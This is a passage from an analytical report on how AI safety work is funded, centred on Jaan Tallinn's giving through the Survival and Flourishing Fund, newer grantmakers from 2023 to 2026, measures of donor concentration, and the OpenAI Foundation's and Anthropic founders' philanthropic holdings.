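| Year | Lowest price of ether | Minimum under the pledge | Amount he gave |
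|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4m | $22m |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $23.8m | $44m |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42.0m | $51m |

Tallinn's giving more than doubled in dollars between 2021 and 2024, while ether's lowest price of the year nearly tripled. Converted at those prices, his giving fell from about 30,600 ether in 2021 to about 24,300 in 2024.

### How SFF divides the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects and evaluates applications, and donors pay for the grants. SFF says it started in 2019 with about $2 million of Tallinn's money, which came through BERI.

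The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains how the fund uses the S-Process (short for "Simulation Process") to recommend grants. SFF recruits outside evaluators, called recommenders, for each round. They estimate how valuable more money would be to each applicant and how quickly that value falls as the applicant receives more. The funder makes similar estimates of the value of letting each recommender direct more money. Software combines these estimates into recommended grants, and the funder can adjust the amounts before making the final decision.

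Suppose a funder lets Recommender A direct $140,000 and Recommender B direct $60,000. A values the first dollar for a research group at 9 points, falling steadily to zero at $300,000. A values the first dollar for a think tank at 6 points, falling steadily to zero at $200,000. A's first $100,000 goes to the research group, which lowers the value of its next dollar to 6 points. A now values the next dollar equally for both applicants, so A splits the remaining $40,000 evenly. B agrees with A about the think tank but sees no value in the research group, so B gives the think tank all $60,000. In total, the research group gets $120,000 and the think tank gets $80,000.

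If the funder instead averaged the two recommenders' values, the research group's first dollar would be worth only 4.5 points. Each applicant would then get $100,000, at which point another dollar for either would be worth 3 points. The research group would get $20,000 less because of B's doubts.

SFF designed its process to favor projects that at least one recommender is excited about, even if others are not. It also adds a simulated recommender whose values are the average of all the recommenders' values, which directed $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025. That year's recommenders were split into three tracks. The Freedom Track, with three of the twelve recommenders, directed $13.99 million, although SFF had expected $2 million to $4 million. The Freedom Track accounted for 97% of the $1.6 million recommended for MIRI.

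About 40 people can also approve quick "Speculation Grants" before a round ends. Manifund puts their combined budget at about $20 million, up from $4 million when the program began. Like FTX's regranting, the program spreads decisions among more people without adding donors.

SFF has tried to bring in more donors in other ways. In 2025 it introduced matching pledges, which recipients can claim only by raising money elsewhere. Tallinn explained that SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested". SFF listed $8.83 million in pledges, at rates between $0.25 and $3 for each outside dollar. To claim the full amount, recipients would need $15.4 million from other donors, and Tallinn would then have supplied 36% of the combined $24.3 million. Some of those donors would probably have given without the match. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) also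 lists grants for other donors to consider, beyond those Tallinn funded.

### Tallinn's dollars and his share

The totals below for 2019 to 2022 are sums of the grants listed on SFF's website. Later totals come from SFF's chart, though the 2026 figure covers only the main round. The last column includes only what Tallinn gave to AI safety through SFF.

| Year | SFF total | From donors other than Tallinn | Tallinn's share of AI safety funding |
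|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1.8m | $0 | under 5% |
| 2020 | $5.4m | $0.7m | unknown |
| 2021 | $19.4m | $1.0m | 13–18% |
| 2022 | $18.2m | $0 | 9–13% |
| 2023 | $33m | $1.5m | 25–31% |
| 2024 | $41m | $1.4m | 23–26% |
| 2025 | $35m | $0 | at most 8% |
| 2026 | $63.1m | $29.0m | unknown |

SFF's grant list shows several rounds with more than one funder before 2026, although Manifund describes the 2026 round as the first. Jed McCaleb gave $1.0 million over 2020 and 2021, and the Casey and Family Foundation gave $0.5 million in 2021. FLI gave $2.5 million over 2023 and 2024, and Blake Borgeson gave $0.4 million in 2024. The 2020 figure also includes $0.2 million from a source listed only as "SAF". Together, these donors supplied about 3% of SFF's money before 2026, so treating the earlier totals as Tallinn's introduces little error.

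The shares are ranges mainly because it is uncertain how much of SFF's money went to AI. In 2025 about 86% did, or between 82% and 89% depending on how one classifies organizations that also do other work. For 2021 and 2022, the lower figure assumes that two-thirds went to AI and the upper one assumes that all of it did. For 2023, the lower figure uses two-thirds of SFF's total and the upper one uses McAleese's estimate of $30 million. The field-wide total for 2021 leaves out Buterin's gift to FLI, and the one for 2022 includes $32 million from FTX.

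SFF's grant list shows a total of $41 million for 2024, about twice the $19.86 million that McAleese used. His figure matches the main round almost exactly but leaves out $16.6 million from SFF's Initiative Committee, which makes grants outside the S-Process, and a $4.1 million round for "flexible hardware-enabled governors", devices meant to enforce limits on how people use AI chips.

At least $10.2 million of the committee's money went to recipients or projects that explicitly mention AI, including $4 million for a safe AI program at Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Another $1.7 million clearly went elsewhere, to the Signal Foundation, Our World in Data and the research company Rootclaim. The committee therefore gave between $10.2 million and $14.9 million to AI safety. Adding the hardware round and the $13.2 million that McAleese already counted brings SFF's AI total for 2024 to between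 $27.5 million and $32.2 million.

This correction lowers Open Philanthropy's share of nongovernment funding that year from 63% to between 53% and 55%, and raises Tallinn's from 13% to between 23% and 26%. Their combined share rises slightly, from 76% to about 78%, but the Herfindahl index falls from 0.43 to about 0.36 because the gap between them is smaller.

Tallinn's share has often changed because other donors gave more or less. SFF's total was almost the same in 2021 and 2022, but his share fell when FTX began giving. In 2023 he gave much more, and his share at least doubled. If all the other donors had given as much in 2023 as in 2022, his share would have risen only to between 16% and 20%. Slightly more than half of the increase therefore came from the loss of FTX's funding and cuts by the remaining donors.

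Tallinn's share fell sharply in 2025, even though SFF gave about $29 million to AI, roughly the same as the year before. Coefficient Giving's main AI fund alone awarded $324.3 million that year. Part of the fall is due to different definitions, because that fund supports some work outside McAleese's narrower category. But even if only half of the fund's grants fit that category, Tallinn's share through SFF would be at most 15%.

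### The groups Good Ventures stopped funding

In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several kinds of work. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and a recommender in SFF's 2024 round, sorted them into four groups:

- Republican-leaning think tanks
- work on digital sentience and other problems that would remain even if AI systems were aligned
- the rationality community, which includes MIRI and the discussion site LessWrong
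- outreach to high school students

Todd also named areas that Good Ventures was funding only partly or not at all. These included some think tanks outside the United States, which did not want to appear influenced by an American organization, and political campaigns, which foundations cannot give to.

He estimated that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. He guessed that many organizations in the affected categories could therefore seek only about 25% of the field's money. He also thought they faced a bar in SFF's round 1.5 to 3 times as high as other applicants did. Partly in response to these gaps, SFF recommended $19.9 million in that round, above its target of $5 million to $15 million.

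McAleese's figures support Todd's guess. Excluding the NSF and the two programs backed by AI companies, funding in 2024 was $88.3 million by McAleese's estimate, and 28% of it came from sources other than Open Philanthropy. Using SFF's fuller total raises that share to about 40%. A quarter is still plausible for many of the affected groups, since the remaining funders did not support every kind of work either.

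| Funding in 2024 | Good Ventures' share | Tallinn's share |
|---|---|---|
| The whole field, without government and company programs | 59–62% | 25–29% |
| Money from everyone except Good Ventures | 0% | 67–70% |

Tallinn was thus the dominant donor available to an organization that Good Ventures would not fund. His share of the money still open to it was larger than Good Ventures' share of the whole field, which was about 60%. Todd estimated that organizations Good Ventures did fund often got 80% of their money from it. The field-wide figure therefore understates donor concentration in both cases.

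Tallinn's own priorities also mattered more to the excluded groups. According to Manifund, these priorities include liability laws, data center certification, limits on the speed of AI development and ways to switch AI systems off. SFF's recommenders may support other work, but Tallinn decides how much to trust each of them and can change the final amounts.

### The 2026 main round

Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder of SFF's main round in 2026. SFF recommended 115 grants totaling $63.13 million in that round, far more than the $14 million to $28 million it had expected. Tallinn's share was $34.10 million (54%) and Moskovitz's was $29.03 million (46%).

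In 2025 SFF recommended $34.33 million, all of it from Tallinn. The total grew by 84% in 2026, but Tallinn's contribution fell by $0.23 million, so Moskovitz's money accounts for the entire increase. Within SFF's main round, the largest donor's share fell from 100% to 54% and the Herfindahl index fell from 1 to 0.50.

SFF became less dependent on Tallinn by taking $29 million from Moskovitz, the field's largest donor. The effect on donor concentration across the field depends on whether Moskovitz would otherwise have given that money through Coefficient Giving, which is unknown.

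Tallinn contributed to all 115 grants and Moskovitz to 70. Their shares of individual grants vary widely:

| Recipient | Tallinn | Moskovitz | Moskovitz's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dovetail | $0.02m | $1.00m | 98% |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $0.67m | $3.01m | 82% |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $0.25m | $0.79m | 76% |
| Atlas Computing | $2.05m | $0.73m | 26% |
| Oath Technologies | $2.73m | $0.24m | 8% |
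| METR | $2.20m | $0 | 0% |

Moskovitz's largest grant in the round went to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. He also supported the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, and gave $94,000 to Non-Trivial, which works with high school students. All three do work in categories that Good Ventures had stopped funding in 2024, so Moskovitz was again paying for some of that work, through a fund whose recommenders chose the grants.

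In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) 2026 grant round, Freedom Track recommenders directed $31.22 million, about half of the total and nearly eight times the high end of SFF's estimate for the track. Main Track recommenders directed $13.49 million, within the $10 million to $20 million range in the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that runs SFF's operations, acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delayed decisions and left some recommended grants unmade.

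That company asked nine outside organizations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants, but the funders made the final decisions. Four of the nine are named publicly, and three of those, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, received grants in the same round. In October, SFF withdrew one recommendation it had already announced, because of the recipient's public statements, and the funders declined to pay the rest.

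The share of the round that went to AI is unknown. Some grants were for other causes, including $1.36 million for a foundation that works on extending human life. If AI received 86% again, it got about $54 million, and Tallinn supplied roughly $29 million of that, the same as in 2025.

### Lightcone Commons

Tallinn and Moskovitz also fund Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure announced in July 2026. Its process is much like SFF's but is meant to take less of applicants' and evaluators' time and to run a round every month. Fifteen evaluators had signed up by November 1.

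Manifund reports the contributions that the launch announcement listed for the first round:

| Funder | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10.0m | 41% |
| Dustin Moskovitz | $5.0m | 21% |
| Anonymous donor | $3.0m | 12% |
| Second anonymous donor | $2.0m | 8% |
| LTFF | $2.0m | 8% |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | $2.0m | 8% |
| Two named individuals | $0.3m | 1% |

Tallinn's $10 million was conditional on another $10 million from other funders, and the other amounts on the list add up to more than that. The full list totals $24.3 million and has a Herfindahl index of 0.25, the same as if four donors had given equal amounts. That is less concentrated than SFF's 2026 round, although the same two men supply 62% of the money. The LTFF's $2 million may include earlier gifts from either man, because both SFF and Open Philanthropy had given to it.

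By November, Lightcone Commons expected to grant about $45 million in the round. It had stopped publishing most funders' contributions, so the source of the additional $20.7 million is unknown. Tallinn's share would be 22% if he still gave $10 million and 68% if he supplied the entire increase. The round also funds work outside AI safety. One early recipient, the prediction market company Manifold Markets, said it was awarded $275,000.

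### Tallinn's giving outside SFF

Tallinn gave about $12 million outside SFF in each of 2023 and 2024, judging by the difference between his own totals and his share of SFF's. The figure is approximate because he counts grants when he pays them, while SFF counts them when it recommends them.

A commenter on Tallinn's 2023 overview listed his ten largest gifts that year. Four of them, worth $5.8 million in total, do not match any grant on SFF's list for the year. They were $2.8 million for the Cooperative AI Foundation and $1 million each for a cooperative AI lab at Carnegie Mellon University, Max Tegmark's research group at MIT and an organization called Meridian Prime.

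Including this giving raises Tallinn's possible share. If all $12 million he gave outside SFF in 2024 went to AI safety, his share that year was as high as 32% and Open Philanthropy's as low as 48%. For 2021, using the $22 million he reported instead of the earlier estimate of $17.5 million lowers Open Philanthropy's share from 59% to 56%, again excluding Buterin's gift to FLI.

Tallinn has also promised at least $5 million toward a prize for AI companies that arrange inspections of one another under independent supervision. The inspections would look for security risks before a company releases a model. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, he will add up to $5 million more if other funders contribute twice as much as he adds. If they contribute the full $10 million, the prize would total $20 million, half of it from Tallinn.

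Tallinn's 2026 commitments to SFF's main round, Lightcone Commons and the prize total at least $49.1 million, close to the $51 million he gave in 2024. But the prize has no deadline, so its $5 million may not reach a recipient for years.

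## New and growing funds, 2023 to 2026

Several AI safety funds opened from 2023 on, and two older organizations, Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic, began to move much more money. The figures below come mostly from the November 2026 edition of Manifund's Bulletin. They also cover the AI Safety Fund, which Manifund leaves out of its main table.

| Fund | Started | Granted in 2025 | Expected for 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
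|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | 2018 | $60m | $200m | target on a deleted web page |
| Macroscopic | 2019 | $30m | up to $100m | plan covering all its causes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 2023 | about $15m | $40m | private communications |
| AI Safety Fund | 2023 | about $5m | $0 | no new grants by November 1 |
| Manifund | 2023 | $5.9m | $8m | $7.05m given by November 1 |
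| GTR Foundation | 2023 | unknown | about $10m | yearly average of a pledge |
| Schmidt Sciences' AI safety program | 2025 | $10m | $20m | outside estimate |
| Astralis | unknown | unknown | $100m | job advertisement |

Only Manifund's own 2026 figure consists mostly of money that donors have already given.

### Funds that started in 2023 or later

JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) to fill urgent gaps quickly. It pools money from several donors, whom Manifund does not name. AISTOF says it has raised more than $30 million and made over 150 grants since September 2023.

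The yearly totals for AISTOF are guesses. In July 2026 Manifund put AISTOF's giving at $10 million a year, which is the $30 million AISTOF reports raising divided by three years. By November the estimate for 2025 alone was about $15 million, and the Trace database showed $47 million since the fund began. Replacing Trace's $25 million for 2026 with the Bulletin's $40 million would raise the Trace total to $62 million, about twice what AISTOF reports raising. Either AISTOF has raised far more since it wrote its description, or the estimates are too high.

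Austin Chen founded Manifund, which runs a regranting program alongside its public proposals. Manifund's totals are firm, but they overlap with AISTOF's because AISTOF makes some of its grants there. AISTOF's Manifund account shows $1.75 million for 2025, or 30% of all the money Manifund moved that year, and $2.77 million for the first ten months of 2026, or 39%.

According to The Decoder's *AI Safety gets a push from Chris Meserole*, the AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with commitments of more than $10 million from philanthropic partners and the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names four of the philanthropic partners: Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. How much each contributed is unknown. In a count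 by donor, Tallinn's contribution belongs with his other giving and Schmidt's with the Schmidt program, so only the rest is new money.

McAleese counted $3.0 million from this fund in 2024. In December 2025 the Forum announced another 11 grants totaling more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. One went to Apollo Research, which was building monitors to detect AI agents that secretly pursue goals of their own. Together, these grants account for about $8 million of the original commitment. The Meridian Institute, which first managed the fund, announced its closure in June 2025, and the Forum took over. The Forum plans to spend the rest on a few narrow projects but had announced no grants in 2026 as of November 1.

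Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, fund Schmidt Sciences, which mainly supports academic research. In February 2025 it announced $10 million for 27 AI safety projects, an average of $370,000 each. It announced 21 more projects in early 2026 but did not publish the amounts. At the same average, they would total $7.8 million.

Manifund's $20 million estimate for 2026 therefore depends heavily on three later calls for proposals, which closed between May and August. Schmidt Sciences was due to decide on two of them in the summer, but by November 1 it had announced no winners for any of the three. The third call offers up to $10 million in total from several backers, including Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA, so Schmidt's share is smaller. The program's director left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, and Schmidt Sciences has not named a successor.

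Astralis would be the largest of the newcomers if its plans succeed. It is a British nonprofit with a Swedish sister foundation, and it funds AI safety work in Europe and Asia, including China. It pools money from "well over a dozen donors", none of whom dominates, and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Its website gives no totals, but according to a job advertisement from August 2026, it granted more than $30 million in its first 18 months, or about $20 million a year. According to the same advertisement, it had already "mobilized" more than $60 million in 2026 and aimed for about $100 million that year. "Mobilized" may include pledges, or gifts that donors made directly on Astralis's advice, so neither figure can be read as a grant total.

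The investor Jan Beckers and his sister Lisa set up the Global Technology Risk (GTR) Foundation in Berlin in 2023. Beckers's pledge of €50 million, which the foundation announced in *German Tech Investor Jan Beckers Commits €50 Million* (2026), therefore expanded earlier giving. The foundation's first grantees included Apollo Research, but the foundation has never published grant amounts. The German release, *Deutscher Tech-Investor Jan Beckers stellt 50 Millionen Euro bereit* (2026), is dated September 16, so at an even pace the pledge would pay out only €2 million to €5 million by the end of 2026, well below the $10 million in Manifund's table.

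### Older funds that grew

Longview advises wealthy clients on grants and runs several pooled funds, so its total combines the gifts of many donors. In 2023 it expected to advise on more than $10 million. According to a staff member, it directed over $60 million in 2025, more than double the 2024 amount. A job advertisement gives $75 million for 2025, but that figure covers all causes.

Manifund's 2026 estimate for Longview fell from $350 million in July to $200 million by November, without any announcement from Longview. The July estimate was based on the running total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. Manifund doubled that $177 million increase. The November figure is the target on Longview's hiring page. If the running total was right, Longview had reached 89% of that target by June, but the increase could also include pledges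 or older gifts that Longview had not counted before.

The best-documented part of Longview's giving is its Frontier AI Fund. According to Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy*, the fund raised $13 million and paid $11.1 million to 18 organizations. It made the payments between December 2024 and September 2025, and they equal less than a fifth of what Longview directed in 2025. Longterm Wiki also describes Longview as funded primarily by Coefficient Giving, though that may refer only to its running costs. If it also applies to the grants, part of Longview's $60 million came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

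Macroscopic dates from 2019 and was previously called the Center for Emerging Risk Research, then Polaris Ventures. Manifund does not say whose money it grants. It planned to give "up to $100 million" in 2026 across AI, animal welfare and work on democracy. Its only named AI program, on governance, has one grants director. Tripling its AI grants in a year would be difficult with so few staff, unless the grants became much larger.

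### Pledges that failed and funds that closed

Jed McCaleb, an earlier donor to MIRI and SFF, also has a foundation, the Navigation Fund. It once announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund found no sign of this giving, and the statement is no longer on the foundation's website.

With SFF's fuller total, Open Philanthropy's share of nongovernment funding in 2024 was between 53% and 55%. Had the pledge added another $20 million that year, the share would have been between 45% and 47%. Counting the pledge as money given would therefore make the field look much less concentrated than it was.

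In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA pledged computing time "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. At $50 million a year, the pledge would be larger than most of the new funds. But it is hard to compare with them, because researchers can use it only for computing, and how much they would have paid for it elsewhere is unknown.

Through 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made 100 to 200 grants a year, totaling $5 million to $6 million annually. In 2025 it made only 20, totaling $1.2 million. EA Funds, its parent organization, closed it in August 2026. The fund's outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related work. Since 2017 the fund had made more than 820 grants worth nearly $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each.

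Of the roughly $3.7 million that remained, about $2.8 million was for existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and $0.9 million started a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The successor had not published any grants by November 1. Several LTFF managers planned to keep making grants part-time through Lightcone Commons and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, an LTFF spinoff from 2023. A simple count of funds would include all three as additions, although many of the same people choose the grants and some of the money is the same.

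BlueDot Impact took over much of the LTFF's role. By November 1, 2026, it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, almost all of them that year. Its quick project grants average about $3,000, and its grants for people changing careers average about $59,000. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provided $25.6 million (36%) of the $71 million BlueDot has raised. It had supplied 40% to 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022, so the fund individual researchers now apply to depends on the same donor to a similar degree.

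### How diverse were FAR.AI's funders?

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems fail and runs workshops for researchers, reported more than $30 million in commitments for 2025 "from a diverse group of leading organizations". Its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), names five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, CSET and the AI Safety Fund. It gives no amounts for any of them, so it is unclear whether FAR.AI depends on one of them for most of the money.

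Coefficient Giving awarded its three-year, $28,675,000 grant in September 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. If the total was exactly $30 million, this grant made up 96% of it, and all other funders combined gave $1.3 million. The Herfindahl index would then be about 0.91, equivalent to 1.1 equal funders.

If FAR.AI's total of "over $30 million" was as high as $35 million, the grant would still be 82% of it. Coefficient Giving's actual share may be higher than either calculation, because both exclude its April 2025 support for FAR.AI. The AI Safety Fund's share was probably small, since its 11 grants averaged about half a million dollars, less than 2% of FAR.AI's total.

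The five funders were not fully independent of one another. Open Philanthropy had been CSET's main funder since its founding, and both Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences had paid into the AI Safety Fund. The five funders' money ultimately came mainly from three households (Moskovitz and Tuna, Tallinn, and the Schmidts) and the AI companies.

FAR.AI looks somewhat less dependent on Coefficient Giving when the large grant is spread over its term, at $9.6 million a year. If all the other money was for a single year, Coefficient Giving's share of that year's budget would be 88% with total funding of $30 million and 60% with $35 million. Even 60% is far more than an equal share among the five named funders.

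FAR.AI planned to use the new money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, start a governance team and support at least 20 fellows a year. It expected diversified funding to help it withstand changes in what donors support. Schmidt Sciences and the others could keep some projects going if Coefficient Giving left, but they would have to give much more to sustain the expansion.

### Why more funders may barely change the largest share

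Suppose existing donors give a total of *G*, and the largest donor gives a share *s* of it. If new donors add *E*, that donor's share falls to *s* × *G* / (*G* + *E*). Only the new donors' total giving affects the result, so thirty new funds giving $1 million each lower that share as much as one fund giving $30 million.

The Bulletin gives 2025 figures for five older funders: Coefficient Giving, Longview, SFF, Macroscopic and the LTFF. Together they gave $535 million, of which $409 million came from Coefficient Giving. AISTOF, Schmidt Sciences and Manifund together gave about $31 million.

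| Measure for 2025 | Five older funders | With the three newer ones |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $535m | $566m |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 76% | 72% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Equivalent number of equal funders | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The number of funders rose by 60%, but the largest funder's share fell by only four percentage points. Including $5 million from the AI Safety Fund and $20 million from Astralis, based on its average yearly pace at the start, would lower that share to 69%. Newcomers would have had to give $283 million, nine times what these three gave, to reduce it to 50%.

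Manifund's $409 million includes some grants for causes other than AI. If we count only the $324.3 million from Coefficient Giving's main AI fund, Coefficient Giving's share still falls, from 72% to 67%, when we include the three newer funders.

### More grantmakers, but how much new money?

The newer funds give applicants more choice. Macroscopic supports work on AI welfare, which is close to the digital sentience work that Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024. Astralis concentrates on regions where American funders have been less active, and the GTR Foundation funds individuals at any career stage.

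Staff numbers also suggest that decisions are less concentrated than money. By Manifund's estimates, twelve funders had the equivalent of 137 full-time staff working on AI safety in November 2026, excluding the OpenAI Foundation. Coefficient Giving had 75, or 55% of the staff but 72% of the 2025 money. These numbers include operations staff but not SFF's part-time recommenders, so they are only a rough measure of who makes decisions.

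AI safety still has few grantmakers. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work and together direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Hazell had recently left Coefficient Giving's AI policy team and was about to join Astralis. Zhang, who runs AISTOF, and Ajeya Cotra, whose work at Open Philanthropy included technical safety grants, both sit on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety program. Separately financed funds can therefore still rely on the judgment of some of the same people.

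Most of the new money is also closed to unsolicited applications. AISTOF, Astralis and Schmidt Sciences, none of which takes general applications, account for $160 million of the $189 million that Manifund expected from newer funds in 2026, including BlueDot. The GTR Foundation, Manifund and BlueDot do take them, and account for the other $29 million, or 15%. *Find Funding Fast* quotes the organizers of a new program for smaller grants, who wrote that a few large funds distribute most AI safety money privately. One donor's $1 million round on grantmaking.ai, a new site that Manifund houses, drew 581 applications in 2026 and funded 33 projects.

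In July 2026, however, Manifund wrote that apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors.

Manifund's figures at the time supported this. It expected roughly $543 million from funders other than Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation. Schmidt Sciences, AISTOF, Manifund and BlueDot made up $40 million of that, or 7%. By November the equivalent share was 31%, or $189 million out of $602 million. Both calculations treat Lightcone Commons as an older funder, because Tallinn and Moskovitz promised most of its initial money.

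Astralis accounts for more than half of the newer funds' expected total in November. Without it, their share would be 18%. Manifund had not listed Astralis in July, so much of the apparent change came from finding one more fund. The $100 million attributed to Astralis is the fund's own goal. The July observation now looks too strong, but better evidence would require Astralis to publish how much it granted.

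A fund's age is also a poor guide to how long its donors have supported AI safety. Longview has existed since 2018, but some of the clients behind its growth may have first given to the field in 2025 or 2026. Conversely, Astralis could be pooling gifts from people who had supported the field for years. Neither publishes a full list of donors, so it is unknown how much of the money came from new ones.

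Small funders can also influence the field more than their share of the money implies. In August 2023, four people gave $143,000 through Manifund's regranting program to start a research group called Timaeus. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. That grant was more than 1,100 times the size of the regrantors' contribution, so their success in finding Timaeus early added to the largest donor's share.

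## Money from OpenAI and Anthropic shareholdings, 2025 to 2026

Two holdings of AI company stock are worth far more than all the money that AI safety funds give away. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away most of their shares. There is little public evidence that this wealth has reached AI safety work.

### How the OpenAI Foundation got its stake

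OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. Its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and its operating company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The Foundation kept control of the company, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It held about 26% of the company, plus rights to more shares.

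The OpenAI Foundation had about $14 million at the start of 2025. By the end of the year it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in share rights, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The $167 billion total, nearly all of it a claim on OpenAI, makes the Foundation the largest American charity by assets, ahead of the Gates Foundation.

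The OpenAI Foundation granted about $41 million in 2025, or 0.02% of its year-end assets. Almost all of it went to 208 community organizations in a $40.5 million round in December, according to the Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. That round was not for AI safety, and Manifund puts the Foundation's AI safety giving for 2025 at zero.

American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which would be $8.4 billion on assets of $167 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so it can give much more slowly.

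### Promises, approvals and payments

By December 2025 the Foundation had committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its term for reducing the risks of AI. It had not said how quickly it would grant the money, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). In 2026 it set a goal of at least $1 billion in one year across all its programs. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would take 25 years to grant, even if all the money went to those two causes.

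| Stage | Amount | Programs | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised, no timetable | $25bn | health and AI resilience | December 2025 |
| One-year goal | at least $1bn | all | June 2026 |
| Being finalized | more than $130m | AI resilience | June 2026 |
| Publicly announced | $815m | all | September 29, 2026 |
| Approved in grant agreements | over $750m | all | September 29, 2026 |
| Paid | nearly $200m | all | September 29, 2026 |
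| Approved | $1bn | all | December 4, 2026 |
| Paid | "hundreds of millions" | all | December 4, 2026 |

The $130 million is the only amount in the table specifically for AI resilience grants. It comes from *Resilience in the age of AI*, by Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the program. He wrote in June that the Foundation was "working to finalize" the grants and would name the recipients soon. Manifund still could not find a list of recipients on November 1.

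The December figures come from an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), which reports that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over eight months. The Foundation appears to have met its one-year goal early, because the goal counts approved agreements. Measured by payments, it would be a much smaller funder in 2026.

### Which parts of AI resilience are AI safety

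Zaremba divides the program into four areas. One is AI model safety, which covers whether models are truthful, reliable and aligned with what people intend. The Foundation wants to support independent institutions that evaluate models, public infrastructure for checking models after deployment, and alignment research. All of this work fits even McAleese's narrow definition of AI safety.

Research on how AI affects young people's learning and development falls outside that definition. The other two areas, defenses against engineered pandemics and against cyberattacks, are harder to classify. Zaremba justifies both partly by the danger that people will misuse advanced AI, but one of his examples, indoor air cleaning, would also work against a natural outbreak.

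The split among the four areas is unknown, but if the Foundation divided the $130 million equally, model safety would get $32.5 million, slightly more than SFF gave to AI in 2025. In November the Foundation was still advertising for a model safety program officer, and Manifund could find only three named staff on the resilience team, one of them the head of bio-resilience. Model safety may therefore get less than a quarter at first.

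Manifund expects the Foundation to give $250 million across all four areas in 2026. Counting only a quarter of that would raise Coefficient Giving's projected share of the year's funding from 54% to 60%, but narrowing only the Foundation's figure would be inconsistent, because Coefficient Giving's projected $1 billion also includes work on pandemics.

Much of the Foundation's other money goes to causes other than AI safety, so counting the $1 billion as AI safety funding would be a serious mistake. The Foundation announced $100 million for life sciences in April. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million for scientific datasets. Another $50 million went to 163 community nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). The Foundation also has a $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation to improve city services.

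### The pledge by Anthropic's founders

Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. They own roughly equal stakes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* cites a Forbes estimate of about 1.8% of the company each. At Anthropic's February valuation of $380 billion, the pledges came to $37.8 billion in total.

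Anthropic's valuation had reached $965 billion by late May, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026). At that valuation, the pledges are worth 7 × 1.8% × 80% × $965 billion, or about $97 billion. This estimate is probably somewhat too high, because each new funding round reduces existing owners' percentage stakes.

Anthropic filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing around the start of June and filed publicly on October 26. Fortune reported in October that a single share, held through a company of the seven founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The founders can therefore give away 80% of their equity without losing that vote, which removes a common reason for founders to delay large gifts.

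They could still delay for other reasons. Critics cited by Fortune say that most signers of the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth, have not yet followed through. David Callahan, the founder of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly at first because they are busy. He expected Anthropic's founders to keep their promise eventually.

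### What founders and staff have given so far

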